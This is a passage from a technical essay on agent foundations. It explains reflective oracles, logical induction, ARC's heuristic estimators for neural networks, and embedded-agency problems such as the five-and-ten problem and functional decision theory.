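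This is a milder form of the Löbian obstacle. The reasoner's beliefs about its individual probabilities can be arbitrarily accurate, yet it must rule out the general claim that they are. One way to avoid this is to use expected values instead of probabilities. For certain quantities, a reasoner can estimate its own estimates correctly and be certain that it does, because it can divide its belief among several hypotheses about itself that average to the right answer.

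*How to express self-referential probability*, a paper in philosophical logic, adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which leaves paradoxical sentences neither true nor false. Some sentences then get only a range of probabilities, which can be as wide as 0 to 1. This avoids the paradox but has a drawback for an agent, which needs definite probabilities to calculate expected utilities.

### Reflective oracles

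An oracle, in the theory of computation, is an imaginary device that answers questions put to it by a program, including questions that no program could settle. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined one for questions of the form "Is the probability that program *M* outputs 1 greater than *p*?" The program *M* may flip coins, and it may consult the same oracle. If *M* always finishes and outputs 0 or 1, a reflective oracle obeys these rules:

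- If the probability is greater than *p*, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than *p*, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random, with any odds.

Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let *q* be the probability of a yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If 1 − *q* were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would never output 1. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always output 1. The only consistent value is *q* = 1/2, which the third rule allows. If the threshold in the query is 0.3 instead, the oracle answers yes 70% of the time, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

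The halting oracle, a more familiar imaginary device, determines whether an ordinary program will ever finish. It can't in general predict programs that themselves use a halting oracle, so it can't replace a reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues used a generalization of the theorem that Christiano had used for P to prove that reflective oracles exist.

They used the oracle to build an agent. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. The agent writes a small program that outputs 1 with probability

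$$\frac{u(\text{action }1) - u(\text{action }0) + 1}{2} = \frac{0.75 - 1 + 1}{2} = 0.375$$

This number is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the number is above 1/2, gets the answer no, and takes action 0. The agent could make this easy choice without the oracle, but the same method works when the payoff depends on another agent that is consulting the oracle about the first agent.

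In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are ordinary deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly. Whatever they show, the loser would have done better to switch, so the predictions cannot both be right. With a reflective oracle, each player shows heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

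This is an example of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions according to the rules. The players here are ordinary parts of the program that describes the world, as rocks and clouds would be, whereas classical game theory starts with a list of players and treats them as a special kind of thing.

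A less welcome consequence of the theorem is that every Nash equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that produces it, so when a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play. The agents also use causal decision theory, judging each action by what it would cause with the other players' choices held fixed. They therefore defect in a single prisoner's dilemma even against exact copies of themselves, whereas two FairBots would cooperate.

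### The grain of truth problem

So far each agent has known the other agents' programs. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who have to learn how their opponents behave over an endlessly repeated game. Each player starts with probabilities for the strategies its opponents might be using, updates them by Bayes's rule, and plays the best response. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if every player gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others are actually using.

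This condition is hard to meet with a large set of strategies. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small set that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also in the set. But if the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the set. Adding the missing response changes what the other player should believe, which changes that player's best response, and so on. AIXI, which cannot be part of any of its own hypotheses, has the same difficulty.

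Leike and colleagues took as their set every strategy that a program can carry out with coin flips and a reflective oracle. This includes all computable strategies. It also includes best responses, roughly for the following reasons:

1. By asking the oracle about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, a program can find the probability of another program's output to any precision.
2. It can therefore combine the predictions of all the strategies in the set, weighted by how probable each one is.
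3. From these predictions it can estimate the value of each action, and it can use the oracle to choose the best, as in the $20 example.
4. The result is again a program with a reflective oracle, so it belongs to the set.

Some programs run forever without producing an output. The oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, so every program on the list counts as a complete strategy.

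Players whose beliefs contain a grain of truth may still not reach a Nash equilibrium if they don't know the rules of the game. An agent that believes an action might do permanent harm may avoid it forever and never find out that it was harmless. Leike and colleagues therefore used Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. If all the agents do this, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium in any computable environment, even one they knew nothing about.

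No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a program could work out the oracle's answer about its own output and do the opposite every time, and the oracle could not avoid the contradiction by answering at random. But Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that converge on the right answers. Their algorithm searches through tables of approximate answers to the first *k* questions. It tests each table by running the programs in question for *k* steps, rejects inconsistent tables, and tries to extend the others. The guesses eventually reach any desired accuracy, but there is no way to tell when they have.

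### The return of the oracle

Nearly a decade later, two of the 2016 authors helped correct the paper. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write that the earlier paper concentrated on Thompson sampling and neither correctly stated nor proved a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their own solution shows that in a known, infinitely repeated game, ordinary Bayesian players whose beliefs cover the whole set of oracle strategies come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium without needing artificial exploration.

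In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing heads about half the time, even though a Bayesian player always has a best response that involves no randomness. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had argued in 2001 that such players would fail to learn. A player randomizes only when both actions have exactly the same expected value, and adding tiny random amounts to the payoffs would make exact ties practically never occur. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of games excludes such arbitrary adjustments, and that the oracle has enough freedom in handling programs that never finish to make the two values exactly equal. This defends the theorem, but it also means that much of the players' behaviour depends on the oracle rather than on what they learn.

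All the players must also share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify when the players are people. They think it is more reasonable for a single agent predicting itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture or the parts of one mind.

Meulemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, used reflective oracles to define an agent whose hypotheses are whole universes, each a program that produces the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent therefore learns about itself and its surroundings together, and its own choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. In the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs, an agent that is sure it faces an exact copy expects 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news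 about the world.

An agent of this kind starts out allowing that other agents may resemble it, because its prior favours simple universes, and a universe in which two agents share code has a shorter description than one in which they are unrelated. Meulemans and colleagues proved that such a prior always links beliefs about the agent with beliefs about its environment, and that for some pairs of agent and environment the link is arbitrarily strong.

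They also devised an alternative to the reflective oracle, called the reflective universal inductor, and proved that it exists. This predictor averages over programs that can query its predictions.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a program can ask about | The output of any program | The inductor's own prediction of the next bit |
| Probability lost to programs that never finish | Assigned to outputs arbitrarily | Left out |
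| Priors of different agents | May differ | Must be the same |
| Planning | Unlimited | A limited number of steps ahead, with small errors |

With either device, the agents' hypotheses include universes that contain the agents themselves, so the grain of truth condition holds. Their predictions become accurate for the events that actually happen, and each agent comes to play a best response, or nearly one, to its beliefs. For agents that use the inductor, the proof requires them to plan ever further ahead with ever smaller errors.

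An agent can accurately predict what happens and still be badly wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Meulemans and colleagues show that for any set of deterministic strategies, however poor, there are beliefs that make each one a best response. An agent may believe that departing from its habits would bring disaster, and so never test the belief. Self-prediction can make this worse, because the agent may take any departure from its habits as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. They also construct cases in which an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead never learns to play the best response to its own beliefs. These cases refute a conjecture about Self-AIXI, a 2023 version of AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them.

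The inductor, like the reflective oracle, is uncomputable. Meulemans and colleagues regard neural networks trained on records of interacting agents as a practical counterpart. Such a network can predict agents that are predicting each other without simulating the endless regress, because it has learned from the outcomes of such interactions. However, they consider training a network to reliably approximate Bayesian prediction with a preference for simple universes an open problem.

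## Logical induction: probabilities for unproved mathematics

The probability function that Christiano and his co-authors constructed in 2013 gives every provable sentence probability 1, however long its shortest proof is. Every coherent probability function does the same, so ordinary probability theory can't describe someone who is unsure about a piece of mathematics. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three colleagues at MIRI proposed a computable way to give sensible probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

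Logical uncertainty is uncertainty that we can resolve by thinking, without any new observation. For example, we might know exactly which program a computer is running, and that it works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but not know what it will print because we haven't done the calculation. If the program's input instead depends on a coin toss that we didn't see, our uncertainty is of the ordinary kind, which we can resolve by looking at the coin and updating using Bayes's rule.

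The laws of probability don't allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact a 7. In logic, any statement implies a true mathematical statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

The usual argument for these laws has the same flaw. If a person's probabilities break the laws, a bookmaker can offer a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses the person money whatever happens. But as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, the bookmaker only needs to know one logical fact that the bettor doesn't, so anyone who isn't logically omniscient is vulnerable. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the test by requiring their reasoner to resist only bookmakers whose computing time is limited.

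### Beliefs as market prices

Their reasoner runs a market in sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents amounts to a probability of 75%. The definition has three parts:

- A *deductive process* publishes a growing list of proved sentences. On day *n* it might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) with a proof of at most *n* characters.
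- A *market* is a computable series of prices, with a price for every sentence on every day.
- A *trader* is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy and sell at the current prices. It has to produce its strategy for day *n* in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

A share may never pay out, because some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every world that is still plausible. A world marks each sentence true or false, and it is plausible on day *n* if it agrees with everything proved so far and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Let *T*ᵢ be the cash and shares that the trader gains or gives up on day *i*. The trader exploits the market if the set

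$$\Big\{\, W\big(T_1 + \cdots + T_n\big) \;:\; n \geq 1,\; W \text{ plausible on day } n \,\Big\}$$

is bounded below but not above, where *W*(…) is the value of the holdings in world *W*. In other words, there is a fixed limit to what the trader could ever lose and no limit to what it could gain. A market is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

A trader can profit from sentences that PA never proves or disproves. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader spends $5 on ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each. Once "φ or ψ" appears on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat this every day.

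The criterion also determines the right price for a sentence about a digit of π. Suppose the market trades the sentence "this digit is a 7" for each of a series of digits too far out for any polynomial-time method to predict, and keeps pricing these sentences at 15 cents. A trader sells one share, waits until the deductive process has settled that digit, and then sells a share on another digit. The trader gains 15 cents when the digit is not a 7 and loses 85 cents when it is. Over 100 bets it takes in $15 and pays out about $10, and over 10,000 bets it makes about $500.

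The trader's possible losses are limited too. It has only one bet open at a time, so even in the worst plausible world it loses at most 85 cents more than it has already lost. An early run of 7s may put it in debt, but its average profit settles at 5 cents a bet, so its total has a lowest point and eventually grows without limit. At a price of 5 cents, a trader that bought shares would profit in the same way. The market can avoid exploitation only if its prices approach 10 cents.

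This assumes that the digits are pseudorandom, meaning that no trader can pick out a subset of them in which 7s are unusually common or rare, even by using market prices. If a trader could, it would bet on that pattern, and the prices would have to follow it.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The prices must prevent traders from exploiting the market, but the traders' orders depend on those prices. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it otherwise will profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues rule out this abrupt switch from buying to selling by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then do neither at some price in between. In effect, traders can respond to prices only with limited precision.

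On each day the algorithm works as follows:

1. It takes the first *n* traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders. Every trader gets its turn eventually.
2. It gives copies of each trader different budgets ($1, $2, and so on), and scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget in some plausible world.
3. It adds up all the trades to form a single trading firm, with weights that shrink fast enough to keep the firm's total possible loss finite. If any trader on the list exploits the market, so does the firm.
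4. It looks for prices at which the firm cannot profit. Imagine raising the price of whatever the firm wants to buy and lowering the price of whatever it wants to sell, always between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a simpler relative of the one behind the 2013 result, guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices the firm doesn't trade, unless it buys at $1 or sells at $0, and it cannot profit from either.

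A computer can find these prices only approximately, so the firm may make a tiny gain each day. The algorithm shrinks the errors so quickly that the gains add up to a finite sum, so the firm never exploits the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner about mathematics. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. A typical proof describes a trader that would get rich if the property failed.

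If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. So every price converges, and the limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution, in which theorems have probability 1 and contradictions have probability 0.

The price of a sentence that can't be proved or refuted ends up strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price sank towards zero. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. It would never risk more than its dollar, yet in some plausible world it would own an unlimited number of shares worth $1 each.

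Convergence alone is easy. A reasoner could give every sentence probability 0 and change this to 1 whenever a proof was found. Logical induction's main achievement is recognizing patterns long before the proofs are found. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take vastly longer on each successive input, with no general proof that its output is always one of these numbers. Running the program on any single input would prove the statement for that input. For large enough *n*, a logical inductor gives the *n*th of these statements a probability near 1 by day *n*, however long the program takes on input *n*. The same holds for any series of theorems that a polynomial-time program can generate, even if the proofs are enormously long. Garrabrant and colleagues compare a logical inductor to G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting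 the next ones.

A logical inductor also learns how statements constrain one another. It may be unable to predict whether the program will output 0, 1 or 2, but its probabilities for the three outputs eventually add up to about 1.

A logical inductor is also well calibrated. Of the statements to which it gives a probability near 80%, about 80% turn out to be true, as long as that frequency converges. It may not converge if, for example, the statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the statements in a block are true if that block's own distant digit of π is even and false if it is odd. The right probability for each statement is 50%. But one block may be entirely true and the next, ten times larger, entirely false, so a reasoner that assigns 50% every time will look badly calibrated on most days.

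### Beliefs about its own beliefs

Sentences of arithmetic can describe computations, and the market is a computation, so some of the sentences it prices are about its own prices. A logical inductor learns to price these correctly. If the price of a sentence on a given day lies clearly between two bounds, the inductor assigns a probability near 1 to the sentence stating this on the same day, with an error that shrinks over time. The reflection principle of 2013 required much the same of its function P, but its proof gave no way to compute P.

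The market can also price liar sentences. Suppose that for each day *n* there is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 80 cents. The prices of these sentences converge to 80 cents, for much the same reason that the liar sentence in the 2013 construction had to have probability exactly 1/2. They come so close to 80 cents that no trader can tell whether the next one will be below it.

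A logical inductor also trusts its future self. Its current probability for a statement approaches the probability it expects to give that statement later. In rough form, its self-trust property is

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

If a logical inductor learns that it will one day assign a statement φ a probability above 95%, it should assign φ a probability of at least about 95% now, even if its earlier probability for φ was low.

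The parent in the tiling problem needed a very similar assurance, that if its successor proves a statement, the statement is true. Löb's theorem rules this out. A logical inductor gets a probabilistic version of the assurance, and it doesn't need to get weaker with each generation, as the theories in a descending chain do. It avoids the paradox because its trust in its later self is slightly imprecise. Let φ be the sentence "my later self will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the later self gives φ 50% or more, φ is false, so the reasoner ought to disregard its later opinion, and it does. The exact theorem allows for this case by replacing the sharp condition "greater than *p*" with one that takes effect gradually around *p*.

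This does not solve the tiling problem. The theorem covers later stages of the same computation, so an agent building a successor of a different design can't rely on it. It also covers only beliefs, while a parent has to approve its successor's actions. Even the trust in beliefs is limited. A logical inductor learns to expect no contradiction in PA in proofs of up to any number of symbols that a computable function can specify. But its probability that PA has no contradiction at any proof length never reaches 1, because PA cannot prove its own consistency.

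### What the theorem leaves out

Nearly all these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days. We could set every price to zero for the first trillion days, and the market would still satisfy the criterion. So a logical inductor eventually learns a pattern, but the criterion doesn't limit how long this takes.

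The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. It searches for prices by trial and error, and it enforces the budgets by checking every combination of truth values not yet ruled out. The number of combinations can double with each extra sentence. Allowing only faster traders would reduce the computation, but the prices would then not reflect the patterns that slower traders would have found.

Other gaps remain:

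- *Generalization.* It would be nice if a reasoner that saw more and more examples of a universal law became certain of the law. No computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit, so this failure is the price of the other properties.
- *Attention.* The algorithm does not decide which questions are worth thinking about, although an agent with a decision to make needs to settle some questions before others.
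- *Impossible suppositions.* Mathematicians can sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. An agent that knows its own program faces a similar question when it considers an action that the program will not take. Garrabrant and colleagues describe how their reasoner handles such questions as "interesting but unclear".

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the work, still calls it a partial solution. I would separate the question of whether a good standard exists from the question of how to build something that meets it.

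The 2016 logical induction result comes close to settling what counts as a good way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Earlier researchers had long lists of desirable properties, some of them incompatible, and no agreement on what would count as success. Garrabrant and colleagues derived most of these properties from a single condition, showed that a program can meet it, and kept it consistent under self-reference. Many of the remaining problems concerned speed or action, and the problems of action lead directly to the question of how an agent fits into the world it acts on. Two years later, *Embedded Agency*, by Garrabrant and Demski, treated logical uncertainty as one topic among many. The timing is consistent with the theorem having freed the field to move on, but in such a small team a change of interest could have had the same effect.

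The second question stayed open. Soares and Fallenstein had hoped for a theory that would show AI programmers what to approximate, as Shannon's search tree did for chess programmers. Logical induction describes an ideal, but its criterion doesn't constrain what happens in any finite stretch of time, so a programmer can't use it to tell whether a real system is close to that ideal.

### Heuristic arguments

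A logical inductor gives a distant digit of π a 10% chance of being a 7 because about 10% of the earlier digits it has seen were 7s. It learns from past results without an explanation of why the pattern should continue. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano has led much of the work, want such an explanation, so they study how to estimate a mathematical quantity from its structure when a full proof is out of reach.

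*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a habit of working mathematicians, who treat two quantities as independent until someone gives an argument that they are not. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime. If the primality of *n* and of *n* + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about one *n* in 190. The same reasoning gives the same figure for *n* and *n* + 1, but one of those is always even, so the estimate must be revised to zero. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), cites a more ambitious example, a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem that Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam published in 1971, long before anyone had a proof.

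Christiano and colleagues wanted an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof, the guess can be overturned by new arguments. Their main open problem was to find an estimator that accepts sound arguments but not spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. This resembles the way a logical inductor's current beliefs agree with its expected future beliefs.

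In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete test. *Competing with sampling* asks for estimates of a neural network's average output that are at least as accurate as those from running the network on random inputs and averaging, given the same computing time. ARC wants to estimate the chance that an AI system does something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure the combined probability. An estimator that used their independence could measure each event separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

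ARC wants estimates that are "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined. The rule of thumb is never to assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Suppose a crude argument suggests that a network's average output over 2ⁿ possible inputs is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it has information about only those 100 inputs. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator could give 1 once it had that explanation.

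ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets a mechanistic estimator do as well as sampling. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. Because an explanation could otherwise just state the answer, ARC requires the estimates to be accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

By 2025 ARC had methods that matched sampling on several random problems, such as estimating how much of a high-dimensional sphere lies on the right side of many randomly placed planes. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) went further, estimating the average output of neural networks with random weights and bell-curve inputs without running any inputs through them. The networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind in which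 each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function.

Their method describes the values in each layer by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Starting from the known inputs, the method calculates the cumulants of each layer from those of the layer before, and reads off the average at the end. For a network of width *n* and fixed depth, the comparison is:

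| Method | Time needed for a mean squared error of about ε² |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | proportional to *n*²/ε² |
| Cumulants, when ε² is at most about 1/*n*² | proportional to *n*/ε² |

The proof covers nonlinear polynomial functions. The experiments used networks of width 256 with ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, its typical error was under 30% for events a hundred times too rare for sampling to detect reliably.

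These networks have random weights, however, so they have no learned structure to explain. Wu and colleagues did use their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. For a fully trained network, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects it will need to watch the training and record structure as it forms. ARC concedes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

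Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he describes its plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. The results on random networks hardly test the second bet, since nobody had to find an explanation for them.

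## Embedded agency: agents that are part of the world they model

Logical induction left open how an agent should reason about an action it can prove it will not take. *Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant, starts from that difficulty. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to influence.

Emmy differs from Alexei in four ways: her inputs and outputs don't all pass through fixed channels, she is smaller than her world, she can reason about and change herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. These differences suggested four problems to Demski and Garrabrant: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. They warn that the problems overlap. For instance, a world much bigger than Emmy may contain copies of her, which would make it unclear which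 outputs are hers.

### Decision theory and the five-and-ten problem

For Alexei, the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures, and he chooses well by finding the input with the best output. Emmy has no such function. She will take only one action, and her choice is a fact about her world like any other. If she knows her own program, she may be able to work out that choice in advance, and then it is unclear what it means for another action to be worse.

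Ordinary probability doesn't help. The probability of a result *B* given an action *A* is

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

and if Emmy is certain that she will not take *A*, this is 0/0.

Proofs can do even worse, as Fallenstein's five-and-ten problem of 2013 shows. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its universe as two short programs that can refer to each other's code:

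- The universe pays $5 if the agent takes the $5 and $10 if it takes the $10.
- The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. If its time runs out, it takes the $10.

An agent that searches for long enough always takes the $5, even though the $10 is better. Let *S* be the statement "if I take the $5, I get 5, and if I take the $10, I get 0".

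1. Suppose *S* is provable. The agent then finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, and takes the $5.
2. In that case the first half of *S* is true, because the universe pays $5.
3. The second half is true as well. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. So if *S* is provable, *S* is true. The agent can prove this by inspecting the two programs.
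5. By Löb's theorem, *S* is therefore provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no logical error, and thinking for longer would not help, because *S* is true of an agent that takes the $5. Two FairBots cooperate in the same way, by acting on a proof of a statement and so making it true, but their statement describes a good outcome.

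The example is slightly rigged, since the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A fairer agent would search for any proof about what each action pays, starting with the shortest, and would take the $10 in this simple universe. But if we replace the universe with an equivalent program that is much harder to predict, a genuine proof has to work through that program. The spurious proof doesn't, so it is shorter, and the agent finds it first and takes the $5 again.

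Adding uncertainty often fails too. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still reason the same way within that 95%. Suppose instead that an agent always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because it would have to be malfunctioning to do so. If that is its only reason for going left, its choice isn't based on anything it has learned about the right path.

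The agent could instead force itself to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It would then learn what happens when it takes an action at random, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished because nobody could foresee it, but the interviewer would see a policy of stealing in the code and not hire the agent.

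A reader of the series suggested a weaker logic, in which a false statement does not imply every other statement. This would block step 3, but the agent would still need some way to work out what would happen if it took the $10.

People have no trouble taking the $10, and Demski and Garrabrant don't expect advanced AI to have trouble with it either. They use the example because it isolates a gap in the theory. The right answer is obvious from outside because we can imagine putting a different agent into the same problem. To imagine that, we must already have divided the world into an agent and everything else. Making that division is most of the difficulty, and Emmy has to do it from inside the world.

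### Functional decision theory

The missing idea is a logical counterfactual, an account of what would follow if a program produced an output that it does not produce. Yudkowsky and Soares built a theory of choice around this idea in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) and used Newcomb's problem to compare it with two older theories. In this problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that the player will take both.

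Evidential decision theory treats the player's choice as evidence about what the closed box contains. A player who takes only the closed box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and one who takes both can expect $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one box. But the theory can confuse a sign of good fortune with a cause of it. If you learned that you were about to pick up a $1 bill and leave a $100 bill, you might infer that somebody nearby was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. The theory also has the 0/0 problem. An agent certain that it will take both boxes can't evaluate the alternative, so it takes both.

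Causal decision theory evaluates an action using a causal graph. It sets the action directly, follows the arrows to the consequences, and leaves everything else unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, the action doesn't cause the prediction, so taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better, even though players who reason this way usually find the closed box empty.

Functional decision theory sets something else by hand, the output of the agent's decision procedure. The predictor's forecast depends on that procedure too, so it changes along with the action, and the agent takes one box. The rule is

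$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x) = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x}) = a)\big)$$

where *P* is the agent's probabilities, *x* its observations and *V* the value of the outcome. The graph *G* covers mathematical facts as well as physical ones. It might have a node for the value of 6,288 + 1,048, and it has one for the output of this very formula, which "do" sets to *a*.

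With the right graph, the five-and-ten problem is easy. The agent sets its own output to "take the $10", follows the arrow to the universe's program and reads off $10. The difficulty is finding the graph. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had shown how to infer causes from observation and experiment, but nobody had shown how to infer logical dependencies. Yudkowsky and Soares called the discovery of these dependencies "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory". They considered replacing the graph with an operation that updates an agent's beliefs as if any given sentence were true, but they did not know how to define it.

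Soares and Fallenstein had raised much the same question in 2014 about an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. If the agent imagines cooperating, it should imagine the copy cooperating too. Functional decision theory requires a way to tell which programs count as copies, but it does not provide one. For example, it does not specify whether a program counts if it runs the same algorithm in another language, or if it makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

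An agent also has to consider what it would have done if it had seen something else. In a game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob honestly states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, an average of 50 cents per game. If she never shows a card, Bob always says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents.

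An updateless agent follows the policy it would have committed to in advance, so it keeps even a low card hidden. This works only if its earlier self could foresee every situation it might end up in. An agent much smaller than its world can't foresee them all, so its difficulty in choosing comes from the limits of what it can know.

### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

Most guarantees about Bayesian learning assume realizability, meaning that the true world is on the learner's list of hypotheses. Alexei satisfies this assumption because he can store every game. Emmy can't store even one complete description of her world, since it would have to include a complete description of herself.

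Some of the theory still holds without realizability. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/8, a Bayesian's total prediction error exceeds that hypothesis's error by at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, even if every hypothesis on the list is false. The Bayesian therefore predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis it has.

A Bayesian agent's beliefs may be useless if all its hypotheses are false. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only the hypotheses that heads comes up one time in three or two times in three. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. When heads is ahead by 10, the odds are 1,024 to 1 for the second hypothesis, and when tails is ahead by 10, they are 1,024 to 1 for the first. The difference between the numbers of heads and tails rises and falls forever, so the agent keeps switching from near certainty in one false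 hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

Demski and Garrabrant list further failures. Probabilities may be badly calibrated, estimates of averages may be arbitrarily far off, and the learner may misidentify causes. For AIXI, the bound on prediction error holds against every computable predictor, but all the known results about the quality of its actions assume realizability.

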